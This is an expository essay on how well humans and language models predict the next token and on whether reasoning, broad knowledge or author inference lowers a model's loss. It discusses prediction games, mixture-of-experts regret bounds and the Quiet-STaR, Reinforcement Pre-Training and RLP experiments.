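Comparing people with modern models requires the same text and the same tokens for both. Before anyone had done this, a presentation from 2020 put human perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which suggested that people were far ahead. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that the 12 was extrapolated from people's ratings of how human some sentences looked, not measured from their predictions. Researchers had fitted a curve relating those ratings to the perplexity of a few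 weak models, then extended it far past the data to the point where a sentence would look fully human.

Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built two games. In the guessing game, a player reads a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guesses the single most likely next token. The website then shows the right token, and the player guesses the one after it. Sixty people, drawn from the lab's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses and were paid $30 an hour. The researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases in which players could not enter the right token, such as a line break.

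The players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a freely available model with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Seven people played for more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had seen the test pages in training, so the researchers checked for this on another collection, the Pile. The GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, a larger relative, were about as accurate on pages they had trained on as on pages they had not (48.1% and 48.3% for the smallest model).

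The players may have struggled partly because tokens are unfamiliar units. A player who knows that the next word is a long surname still has to guess where the model's vocabulary splits it. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore looked separately at tokens that are whole words, which make up 62% of the total, and found a considerably smaller gap between people and models. They could not say why. Unfamiliar tokens may have been holding the players back, but the filter also removes many rare proper names, and a model trained on far more text than any person has read can predict much better which names are likely. If that explains the smaller gap, part of the full gap would come from wide knowledge.

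Pooling people's top guesses may not help much. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Goldstein and others, in which 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript and GPT-2 predicted 36%. Cover and King's committee combined bets instead of top guesses, which could explain why its result seems at odds with this one. If ten people all think "doctor" is the most likely word and "nurse" a close second, a vote produces only "doctor". Pooled bets would also put plenty of money on "nurse", which lowers the log loss when "nurse" is the next word.

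### Comparing two tokens at a time

Accuracy depends only on the top guess, so the other game is meant to estimate perplexity. In each round, a player sees a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token. One is the true token, and GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, generated the other. The player rates how likely the first candidate is to be the true one by choosing one of eleven percentages from 1% to 99%. Choosing 80% means the player considers the first candidate four times as likely as the second.

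Enough of these ratios add up to a probability. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a player considered one wrong token half as likely as the true one and the other a quarter as likely. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the player is giving the true token 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 0.57, and loses 0.81 bits. In general, if $h(y)$ is the probability that the player implicitly gives to the true token $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is how likely the player thinks token $x$ is relative to $y$, then

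$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}$$

With a real vocabulary the sum has about 50,000 terms, so the researchers asked only about candidates that GPT-2 small produced, and gave extra weight to its rarer choices so that each one stood in for the many it didn't produce. A player who knew GPT-2's habits could suspect that any token typical of it was a wrong answer, and would then be judging the model's style instead of the text. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the payoffs so that, in theory, the best strategy was to report how likely each token was to follow the passage.

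Fifty-four people played the game, producing 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages. Human perplexity was higher than GPT-2 small's, and the differences between people and models were much larger than half a bit per token. Restricting the analysis to whole-word tokens, which had narrowed the gap in accuracy, did not change the overall result.

The exact human figure is not reliable. With only about ten sampled candidates per passage, the method tends to underestimate any predictor's loss, which makes the players look better than they are. The underestimate was up to about half a bit when the researchers tried a similar procedure, with more samples, on models whose true loss they knew. Other features make the players look worse. Some found the scoring confusing, and nobody could express a confidence above 99%, so even a player who was certain of the true token could only call each alternative 99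 times less likely. With 50,000 alternatives, that would give the true token a probability of about 1/500 and a loss of 9 bits. The researchers tested the effect of this cap by rounding the models' answers to the same eleven options. When they rounded both the models' and the people's answers more coarsely still, the models got much worse and the people hardly did.

People also bet badly, whatever the rules of the game. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* points out that they overrate unlikely events, as buyers of lottery tickets do, which raises the entropy estimate from any betting game. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that poor calibration probably explains part of their players' high perplexity. Poor calibration can't explain the result of the guessing game, because players gave no probabilities.

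### What beating the players shows

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were not better thinkers than the people they beat at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, and that some people at the time still outperformed language models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They explain that writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well means weighing every plausible continuation, using features of the text unrelated to whether it makes sense. Some of those continuations depend on more knowledge than a person can remember.

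So a model can predict text better than people without reasoning more deeply than they do. This undercuts the quick argument for the strong view that infers superhuman intelligence directly from superhuman prediction. Reasoning could still help a predictor, though. Suppose a person beats a model by 5 bits on one token in a hundred, where predicting the token takes some reasoning, and loses to it by 0.1 bits on each of the others. The person's average is then worse by about 0.05 bits per token, although the person is much better where reasoning counts. Shlegeris and colleagues did not sort their tokens by whether they called for inference, so we can't tell from their results whether something like this happened.

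The players had little time to reason anyway. At 500 tokens in five hours, the most persistent ones spent about 36 seconds on each guess. Rounds of the comparison game took about 15 seconds, and the instructions told players "Don't overthink this". That is too little time to work through a derivation or read up on an unfamiliar subject. The players weren't allowed to look things up, whereas Shannon's reader had a dictionary. A model's computation per token is also limited, but it has learned from a vast amount of text, so being unable to look things up hurts its predictions far less.

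The players also weren't experts in what they were reading. A random web page might be about knitting or contract law, and a person who knows one subject well will usually be given a page about another. In the acetic acid example, a chemist would expect "4.76", while most of the Facebook group would have no idea. A committee with a specialist for every page would be a fairer opponent for the model, which is close to Kulveit's idea of having everyone on Earth study one other person's writing. If specialists with a free afternoon and a library still lost to a model on the tokens that have to be worked out, that would be much better evidence of deep reasoning than any of these experiments provides.

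Another objection is that people predict better than any game can measure. Fluent readers constantly anticipate words without effort, and asking them to name a token or choose a percentage may capture only part of that skill. Shannon thought speakers of a language have enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. His method drew on that knowledge more directly than the token games do, because a reader with a feel for the next letter can simply say it.

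Researchers can study readers' silent predictions without asking for guesses, because readers tend to slow down at words they did not expect. If the brain's predictions were as good as a large model's, a model's probabilities should account for reading behaviour better and better as models improve. But according to Oh and Linzen (2026), language models have become better at predicting the next word over the past few years and worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to current models predicting upcoming words much better than human readers can, so a model may give a high probability to a word that slows a reader down.

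This is evidence that a hidden human ability does not close the gap, at least when people read in the ordinary way. It doesn't show what readers can predict after stopping to think.

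## Working out how much wide knowledge lowers the loss

If people predict web pages worse than small models do largely because nobody knows enough about every subject, wide knowledge must lower the loss a good deal. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much. It uses an idealised predictor that has access to many people's predictions and does no thinking except to track whose have been best so far.

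### A mixture of authors

Suppose each of *N* authors can give a probability to every possible next token of any text. The mixture of authors starts with a weight of 1/*N* on each author, and its prediction for a token is the weighted average of their predictions. Once the true token appears, the mixture multiplies each author's weight by the probability that author gave the token, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

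Suppose we mix the two imaginary predictors of the acetic acid answer with equal weights. The one with the large memory gave 4.76 a probability of 1/2 and the one with good arithmetic gave it 1/32, so the mixture gives it 17/64 and loses 1.91 bits. The predictor with the large memory now has 16/17 of the weight, but it is the worse of the two at predicting the next number, 4.28. The mixture gives 4.28 a probability of only 1/17 and loses another 4.09 bits. Its total loss is 6 bits, the same as each predictor would have lost alone.

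In general, let $P_i(x_1\ldots x_t)$ be the product of the probabilities that author *i* gave to the first *t* tokens. Before token *t*, the author's weight is $P_i(x_1\ldots x_{t-1})$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all authors. The mixture's probability for token *t* is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_i P_i(x_1\ldots x_t)}{\sum_i P_i(x_1\ldots x_{t-1})}$$

When we multiply these fractions together over a document *x* of *n* tokens, each numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is the plain average of the probabilities that the authors gave to the whole document, and this average cannot be smaller than the best author's share of it:

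$$M(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i(x) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\,P_{\text{best}}(x)$$

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives the result:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{best}}(x)} + \log_2 N$$

The mixture's total loss on the document exceeds the best author's by at most log₂ *N* bits. The proof doesn't assume that anyone on the list wrote the document. The authors don't have to predict consistently either, as *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) points out for the same algorithm. If the starting weights are unequal, the bound is log₂(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is the best author's starting weight. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, mention the drawback that the mixture never does better than its best member on any one document. This is because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

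### Twenty bits against five hundred

With a million authors, log₂ *N* is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token over a document of 1,000 tokens. Doubling the number of authors adds one bit, and with all eight billion people alive the total would be about 33 bits.

Now suppose that a predictor used the wrong author's predictions throughout, and assume that these lose 0.5 bits per token more than the right author's. Over 1,000 tokens the extra loss is 500 bits, 25 times the mixture's. The wrong author's extra loss keeps growing with the length of the text, while the mixture's extra loss from not knowing who is writing does not. At 0.5 bits per token, about 40 tokens are enough to overcome odds of a million to one against the right author.

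The advantage grows with the number of documents. Over 1,000 such documents, each best predicted by a different author, any single author would lose about 500,000 bits more than the right authors would. A mixture that started afresh on each document would lose at most 20,000 bits more than the right authors. So the mixture can predict the whole collection better than any author on its list, even though it never predicts a document better than the best author for that document.

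The figure of 0.5 bits is the right order of magnitude, judging by one experiment. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, gave copies of three language models further training on one kind of text each, such as numerical, spatial or social text. On new text of its own kind, the average copy had a perplexity 22% to 40% lower than the original model, or 0.36 to 0.74 fewer bits per token. However, the copies were experts in a kind of text, not individual people, and they were compared with a generalist rather than a specialist in the wrong subject. Part of the gain may come from learning how the training examples were laid out.

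A real model has to work out from the text whose predictions to use, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on text from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. One version also received a marker naming the source before each passage. Such a marker could save an ideal mixture of eight sources at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per passage, or 0.003 bits per token over their passages of 1,024 tokens. In the largest model the marker lowered perplexity from 13.6 to 13.4, about 0.02 bits per token. In two smaller models it made no difference or raised perplexity very slightly. These small effects suggest that the models needed little help recognising the source.

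In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a case in which the right answer is known. He generated 10,000 articles of an imaginary encyclopedia, each a list of ten statements by one author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed everything in both. He trained a small network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote each one. A linear rule applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, Bayes' rule would also be right about 98% of the time. It would fail only when an author who believed everything began with five statements from the same set. Three types of author are far fewer than a million, but the network learned to identify them only because doing so improved its predictions.

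### Documents with more than one author

The calculation belongs to a field called prediction with expert advice, in which an expert is any source of predictions. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) defines a predictor's regret as the difference between its total loss and that of some reference, such as the best expert in hindsight. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), the guaranteed regret for bounded losses in general grows with the square root of the sequence length. For log loss, it stays at log₂ *N* regardless of document length, so 20 bits matter little by the end of a long page.

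Many documents have more than one best author, though. A news story may quote a chemist and then a lawyer, and by the time the lawyer speaks, the lawyer's weight may be close to zero. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method of 1998 deals with this by assuming a small, constant chance that the writer changes at each token. After every token it takes that fraction of all the weight and shares it out equally, so anyone can recover. Koolen and de Rooij give its guarantee. With *m* switches in *n* tokens, and a well-chosen chance of switching, the loss above that of the best sequence of authors is at most

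$$(m+1)\log_2 N \;+\; (n-1)\,h\!\left(\frac{m}{n-1}\right), \qquad h(\alpha)=\alpha\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the authors, and the second is the number needed to locate the switches. For a million authors and three switches in 1,000 tokens, the terms are 80 and 29 bits, or about 0.11 bits per token in total. If the four stretches were equally long, predicting all of them as if the first author had written them would add 375 bits, again at 0.5 bits for each of the other 750 tokens.

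Each switch adds about 30 bits to the loss, and it takes about 60 tokens of better prediction to make up for that. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a ten-word quotation. An interview that alternates between two people is easier than it looks, because the method doesn't have to find them again at each turn. Koolen and de Rooij cite Olivier Bousquet and Warmuth, who prove good bounds when the best experts come from a small pool.

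Predicting a sentence may also require two people's knowledge at once. In the acetic acid example, Bayes' rule shifted nearly all the weight to the predictor with the large memory just before the arithmetic mattered. A predictor that ignored the evidence and averaged the two equally at both numbers would lose 1.91 bits each time, or 3.8 bits instead of 6. Averaging token by token can therefore beat every member on a single document, which is presumably how Cover and King's committee could have outscored its best player. The best proportions are usually unknown in advance, but for two predictors, learning them along the way adds only about half of log₂ *n* plus at most one bit to the loss over *n* tokens, or 6 bits over 1,000 tokens. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) argues for combining experts this way because often none of them predicts well throughout, and even one very bad prediction adds a lot to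 the log loss.

### The depth inside breadth

Wide knowledge still doesn't replace reasoning. The bound limits how far the mixture falls behind the best author, but the best author's loss could be anything. The chemist on the list gives 4.28 a high probability only after doing the calculation. The mixture gets that prediction without doing the calculation because we assumed that every author's predictions were available. A language model isn't given those predictions, so to match the mixture it has to do the equivalent of the chemist's calculation itself, and the equivalent of a tax lawyer's or a chess player's reasoning on other text.

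Wide knowledge requires reasoning up to the depth of the authors' own, wherever their reasoning shows in the text. A model that could only recognise chemistry and predict that answers tend to be numbers between 0 and 14 would have a much higher loss than the mixture. Finding a model with good reasoning and a low loss is therefore not evidence against the mixture account.

Predicting human text well does not require the best reasoning on every page. If the first few lines show that a confused student is writing, a mixture of authors puts most of its weight on those who make the student's mistakes, and it will predict a wrong pH. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit. A model that exactly reproduces an equally weighted mixture of experts gives answers that are on average no better than the best expert's. The paper leaves mixtures weighted by Bayes' rule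 to future work.

### What the author knew and had not yet written

So far the mixture has left out the information gap between writer and reader. Consider a mechanic's note:

> The engine cut out whenever it got hot and started again after ten minutes, so I replaced the crankshaft sensor.

The mechanic had tested the sensor and found it dead before writing the note. Another mechanic who reads as far as "replaced the" knows only the two symptoms and has to guess what comes next. The mechanic who wrote the note would also have to guess if they read it years later with no memory of the car.

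The ideal prediction has to average over both kinds of ignorance. Let *a* be the author and *z* whatever the author knew but had not yet written. Then

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text}) \;=\; \sum_a\sum_z \; p(a\mid\text{text})\;\, p(z\mid a,\text{text})\;\, p(\text{next}\mid\text{text},a,z)$$

The first factor is the mixture's weight for each author. The middle factor is the probability of each thing *z* the author might know, which the author never had to work out. The last factor describes how an author who knows *z* continues, which here means naming the part. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula without a separate term for the author. It treats written text as the compressed result of a longer train of thought, and prediction as an average over the thoughts that could lie behind the text so far. Andreas describes hidden beliefs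 and goals that shape what an author goes on to write.

Suppose that, given the symptoms, the sensor is at fault 60% of the time, the fuel pump 30% and the ignition coil 10%. A predictor that works this out loses 0.74 bits when the note says "crankshaft sensor". One that knows only how often garages replace each part might give the sensor 5%, and lose 4.3 bits. The difference of about 3.6 bits is the reward for diagnosing the fault from the two symptoms, which the mechanic never did because they had a meter. The entropy of these odds is 1.3 bits, so even the first predictor loses that much on average.

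The mechanic knew the answer when writing the note and probably left out unrelated symptoms, so the omissions are also evidence. A predictor that uses them is reasoning about the writer as well as the engine, which repairing a car doesn't require.

As with the drug trial, wide reading may supply these odds without any reasoning about engines. The amount of inference needed to close an information gap depends on what is hidden. Ruan and colleagues use a puzzle in which two consecutive square numbers differ by 35 and the reader has to find the larger. Whoever set it could have squared 17 and 18 and subtracted. The reader has to work backwards, solving 2*n* + 1 = 35 to get *n* = 17 and then squaring 18 to get 324, which is ordinary schoolwork.

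The extreme case is Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a version of this in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. The hidden *z* is the pair of primes. If factoring large numbers is as hard as cryptographers assume, then for long enough entries no efficient program that predicts each token from the text so far comes close to the right probabilities. This applies to every author in the mixture, including the one who wrote the entries, if they have only the page. The mixture's total loss stays within 20 bits of the best author's, but the best author loses hundreds of bits on a single entry with primes of a few hundred digits.

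The mixture account therefore goes no further than the middle factor. It covers whatever at least one author could have predicted from the page, but an ideal predictor would also infer things that no author could. How much of a real model's loss depends on such inferences has to be measured.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumed a fixed list of authors, enough text to learn each one, and no limit on the model's size.

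New writers keep appearing, and some text, such as sensor output, has no human author. The bound still holds for a document by someone not on the list, but the best available author may be a poor match. Gururangan and colleagues, whose models had a separate set of parameters for each of the eight sources, warn that choosing a single set for unfamiliar text can make predictions worse. A weighted combination did better on new kinds of text. Lengthening the list adds little to the loss. If authors differed in ten respects, with a hundred possibilities for each, there would be 10²⁰ of them, and identifying one would take about 66 bits. But almost none of those authors exist, so the model would have to work out how, for example, an Ottoman tax specialist who writes in forum slang would continue a sentence. The mixture account assumes that the model can already do this.

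An author who gives zero probability to a token that then appears, perhaps because it is a misprint, loses all weight for the rest of the document. A small change to the list guards against this. Koolen and de Rooij describe a method due to Vladimir Vovk that lets a cautious expert, who spreads probability evenly over all tokens, stand in for the best author now and then.

The second assumption fails because most people have published very little. Ten novels come to roughly a million words, while the smallest of the eight sources that Gururangan and colleagues trained on had 700 million. They assumed that every source had enough data and left rare sources to future work. For most authors, a model has to infer nearly everything from people who write like them, so the right author will save less than the supposed half a bit per token. Even a prolific author's writing doesn't cover every situation.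 Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that every expert chooses an answer in every situation, but they acknowledge that in chess this is very unlikely to hold beyond about the fifteenth move, because there are so many possible games.

A model is too small to hold a complete predictor for each of a million authors, so the authors have to share parameters. At the smallest size Gururangan and colleagues tried, giving each source some parameters of its own and weighting them to suit the text lowered perplexity from 19.9 to 17.8, a drop of 0.16 bits per token. At the largest size, the same change lowered the loss by only 0.02 bits per token. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports that splitting a model by subject lowered perplexity by 2.2% on average, about 0.03 bits per token. Sharing parameters therefore seems to raise the loss of larger models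 only slightly, at least when the text is divided as coarsely as in these tests.

Limited size is a much more serious obstacle when the hidden part is hard to infer. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider text in which a logical formula is followed by values that make it true. Checking the values is quick, but predicting them from the formula can require a search. They prove, on a widely held assumption about such problems, that an ordinary model's parameters would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, however much data and computation went into training. A model that first generates hidden variables of its own avoids this limit, but nobody can efficiently calculate the probability it gives to a text, because that requires summing over every possible value of the hidden part, as in the sum over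 *z* above.

A loss close enough to the entropy would rule out missing inferences that cause detectable errors. Cao and Vempala prove this for any test that looks at *k* tokens at a time and flags, for example, a false step in a calculation. If a model's shortfall is *s* nats per token, the rates at which the test flags the model's text and real text differ by at most √(*ks*/2). Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points over 20 tokens would require a shortfall of at most 0.001 nats, or 0.0014 bits, per token. The largest Delphi model had an estimated shortfall of at least 0.16 bits per byte, more than a hundred times as large. A model with that shortfall may still reason well, but its loss doesn't guarantee it.

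## Measuring how much reasoning lowers the loss

The most direct way to measure how much reasoning lowers the loss is to have a model write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text for its own use, before it predicts the next token. Its log loss is then compared with its loss when it predicts straight away. The chain of thought adds no outside information, only extra steps in which the model can use what its parameters and the preceding text already contain, so the difference in loss measures how much those steps improve its predictions.

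Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quiet-STaR* that a model which already gives every continuation its true probability gains nothing from thinking before it predicts. A real model can gain by getting closer to those probabilities. A thought may help by bringing up a stored fact that the model would not otherwise have used, repeating a calculation that the author did, or making an inference that the author never made. Only the inference goes deeper than the author, so the total gain from thinking is larger than the part people disagree about.

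### A thought after every token

An earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), trained a model on the chains of thought that had led it to correct answers to set questions. Quiet-STaR replaces the questions with web pages and the answers with the text that comes next. Zelikman and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, an openly available base model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it further on OpenWebMath, a collection of mostly technical pages, and in a separate run on C4, a broader sample of the web.

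During training, the model generates a short thought after every token of a passage. Each thought can use the real text up to that point but not the other thoughts, so the model can generate them all in parallel. A small extra network then sets a weight for mixing the prediction made after the thought with the one made without it. Early in training, the thoughts are mostly noise and would make predictions worse, but the network can keep their weight near zero until they become useful.

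The last step trains the model to produce useful thoughts more often. The model generates several thoughts at the same point in the text, and each thought's reward is how far it brings the total loss on the next few true tokens below the average for all the thoughts there. If one of two thoughts leads to a loss of 8 bits on the next four tokens and the other leads to 12, the average is 10, so the first gets a reward of 2 bits and training makes thoughts like it more likely. The second would get −2, but the researchers ignored negative rewards because this made training more stable. They scored several tokens instead of one because a thought may help little with the exact next word and still help with the rest of the sentence.

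On average, thinking hardly improved the prediction of tokens, because most stayed about as predictable as before and only a small fraction of difficult ones became much easier. Zelikman and colleagues had expected this, since a reader who sees "the person is run-" doesn't need to think to expect "ing". In a page about trigonometry, thoughts helped mostly where the model had to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or how the next step of a proof begins. In a text about magnesium nitride, a thought about the reaction that forms the compound helped the model predict that people make it by heating magnesium. Thoughts like these help a model make better use of its wide knowledge and involve little inference.

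Test scores rose much more than prediction did. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the model had to answer without writing out a solution. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% after training on OpenWebMath, and to 8.1% after training on C4. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 47.2% with OpenWebMath and 42.6% with C4. The researchers had not trained the model on either test, and longer thoughts produced larger gains. Still, 10.9% is a low score. The original model got 40.6% of a sample of 128 GSM8K problems right when it wrote out its working and took the most common answer from eight attempts.

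### Ten bits in a thousand tokens

Thinking can raise test scores while barely changing the average loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thinking raises the probability of five tokens in a 1,000-token document from 1/8 to 1/2 and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss on each of the five falls from 3 bits to 1, which lowers the total loss by 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per token. By comparison, a mixture of a million authors adds 20 bits of loss in identifying the right one, and using the wrong author would add 500 bits.

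If the thoughts added 0.01 bits to the loss on each of the other 995 tokens, they would cancel almost all of this small reduction. A model that thinks before every token therefore needs a way to ignore its thoughts when they don't help, such as Quiet-STaR's mixing weight.

On the five tokens themselves, though, the improvement is very large. A model that samples from its own probabilities would get each of them right half the time instead of one time in eight. If a test's questions depend on tokens like these, the model's score quadruples. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of any ability that is rarely needed to predict text, however useful that ability is for solving problems.

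### Rewarding the right token

In Reinforcement Pre-Training, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought, and then predicts what comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it's wrong. It makes eight attempts at each position in the text, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

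The researchers trained on text from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so they used a small model to find the places where the next token was uncertain, and trained only on those. They started with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already do some written reasoning.

The test used 200 samples held out of training, with the tokens sorted into easy, medium and hard sets by how uncertain the starting model was about them. Even the easy tokens had to exceed a minimum level of uncertainty, so the easy set leaves out tokens that any model gets right. The table gives the percentage of tokens that each model predicted correctly.

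| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (the starting model's own base), predicting directly | 41.9 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, thinking first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, thinking first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The trained model scored 3 to 4 points higher than the starting model on every set, a relative gain of 8% on the easy set and 16% on the hard one. On average it matched a related model with 32 billion parameters, so on this kind of text, thinking helped about as much as doubling the model's size.

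The starting model predicted very badly when it thought first, although it could reason. It had presumably learned to solve problems, which is a different task from working out how someone else's solution continues. So if a model doesn't benefit from thinking, that may only mean it hasn't learned which thoughts help with prediction.

One of the trained model's chains of thought gives an idea of what the model learned. The text so far explains how to calculate the magnitude of a vector and ends with "we can go over some". The chain of thought lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as common continuations, since teaching materials often give steps or examples after an explanation. The model is working out what this kind of author usually writes next, without doing any mathematics. This is a sensible way to predict text, but it involves no reasoning deeper than the author's.

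These percentages are hard to convert into bits. Suppose a model names one token after thinking and is right 24% of the time. If it gives that token a probability of 24% and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others, its average loss is about 12.7 bits. A model that predicts directly may be right slightly less often and still lose only a few bits, because its second and third guesses are good. A reward of 1 or 0 for the named token doesn't train a model to make good second guesses.

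The measured gain also depends on which tokens are counted. If one token in five on a page were difficult enough to count, and thinking raised accuracy on those by 3.5 points without changing the rest, accuracy on the whole page would rise by 0.7 points. The one-in-five share is invented. The real share is probably lower for news or fiction than for competition mathematics, where much of the text consists of steps in an argument.

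Dong and colleagues also picked the test tokens by the starting model's uncertainty, which may put that model at a disadvantage against any other. The bias is probably small, because Qwen2.5-14B, which has the same number of parameters, beat the starting model by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on those tokens.

### Rewarding the bits saved

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the quantity that log loss measures. If $x$ is the true next token and $c$ is a chain of thought, the reward for $c$ is

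$$r(c) \;=\; \log_2 \frac{p(x\mid \text{text}, c)}{\bar p(x\mid \text{text})}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability after the thought and $\bar p$ is the probability that a slightly older copy of the model gives without one. (The paper uses natural logarithms.) A thought that raises the true token from 1/8 to 1/2 earns 2 bits, and one that lowers it from 1/2 to 1/8 costs 2 bits. The researchers prove that the expected reward equals the loss without the thought minus the loss with it, so the training directly rewards lower loss.

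The comparison copy follows the model with a delay, because the difference between them would vanish if the copy kept up exactly, and the comparison would become too easy if the copy never changed. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the model can't earn rewards by making the copy worse, because the model would have to get worse first, which would already lower its reward.

The method, RLP (reinforcement learning pre-training), also differs from the Microsoft one in that it applies the reward to one randomly chosen token in each document instead of selecting difficult tokens. Generating a long chain of thought before every token would take too much compute. With RLP's limit of 2,048 tokens per thought, a page of 1,000 tokens could need two million tokens of thinking, even with only one thought per token.

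They first applied it to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 5.83 for the original model to 4.48 for the trained one, a reduction of about 0.38 bits per token. That is nearly forty times the hypothetical 0.01 above. On mathematics and general reasoning problems, perplexity fell from 2.91 to 2.36, or about 0.30 bits per token.

The saving would be strong evidence that ordinary text rewards reasoning if thinking before each token produced all of it, but that isn't clear. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't make clear whether the trained model wrote thoughts when they scored it. They compare its perplexity only with the original model's, not with that of a model given the same additional text by ordinary pretraining, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with thinking. The saving was also larger in bits on Wikipedia than on the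 reasoning problems, which is odd if the model was mainly reasoning better, although the reasoning problems had less loss to remove. And a model with 1.7 billion parameters has a lot to gain from anything that helps it use its knowledge.

The evidence from tests is better controlled. Training on web pages in question-and-answer form, which are not quite a random sample of the web, raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 34.2% to 42.1%. With the collection of reasoning problems, the method reached 43.4%, while ordinary pretraining reached 38.0% using the same amount of computation to cover 35 times as much text. Ordinary pretraining evidently misses some of the useful reasoning practice that text contains.

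Here too, an example thought suggests that the model was mostly predicting what the author would write. A news report describes a tree-ornament competition for West Virginia schoolchildren and breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model's thought is that the article is going through the contest's details, and that the next sentence will probably say what the winners receive or how organisers will display the ornaments.

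Hatamizadeh and colleagues also doubt that Dong and colleagues' result applies to base models, because the model in that experiment could already reason. When they trained the same small base model on the same amount of text with each method, RLP scored 43.4% on the tests and Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 41.7%.

### Is there little to gain, or were the models too weak?

Quiet-STaR's small average gain has two possible explanations. Ordinary text may contain few tokens that longer reasoning would help predict, or it may contain many that a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't predict better with only short bursts of reasoning.

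Zelikman and colleagues' observation that most tokens hardly changed favours the first explanation, as does the content of the average web page. The second also has considerable support. The thoughts in their main experiments were only about as long as a short sentence, such as 8, 12 or 16 tokens, which is too short to work through an integral. Their training was also fragile. When they removed the mixing weight and had the model rely entirely on its predictions after thinking, it quickly learned to ignore the thoughts. They also expected a better model to gain disproportionately more.

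Experiments with RLP suggest that the length of a thought matters. With a limit of 64 tokens, the small model's average test score fell from 34.0% before the training to 11.5% after it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens the average was 38.9%, and with 2,048 it was 42.2%. Doubling the limit again made almost no difference. The model may have had nothing more to gain from thinking longer, or it may have been too small to keep a longer argument on track.

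Measuring the loss of several sizes of model on the same ordinary pages, with and without long thoughts, would help decide between the explanations. If predicting text rarely rewards deep reasoning, the number of bits saved by thinking should level off quickly as models get better at it, but if the early models were too weak, the saving should keep growing. Each model would also need to be compared with an otherwise identical one trained on the same text without thoughts.

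Even a large reduction in loss wouldn't establish that prediction rewards reasoning deeper than the author's. The examples from these three experiments involve recalling a fact or guessing what this kind of author would say next, which a knowledgeable reader could also do. A better test would be to check whether thinking also lowers the loss on text where the author recorded an outcome without understanding it, such as case reports or measurements.

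### Frequent procedures and rare facts

The average also doesn't show how many places a single improvement can help. The name of an Ottoman tax official is useful on a handful of pages, while subtraction is useful in recipes, accounts, chemistry answers and sports reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a short procedure would save 3 bits on one token in 50,000 and a fact would save 6 bits on one token in 100 million. The procedure would lower the average loss by 0.00006 bits per token and the fact by 0.00000006, so a model would have to learn a thousand such facts to match the procedure. All the facts a model lacks may still add up to much more than all the procedures it lacks, but one procedure can be the better use of its limited space.

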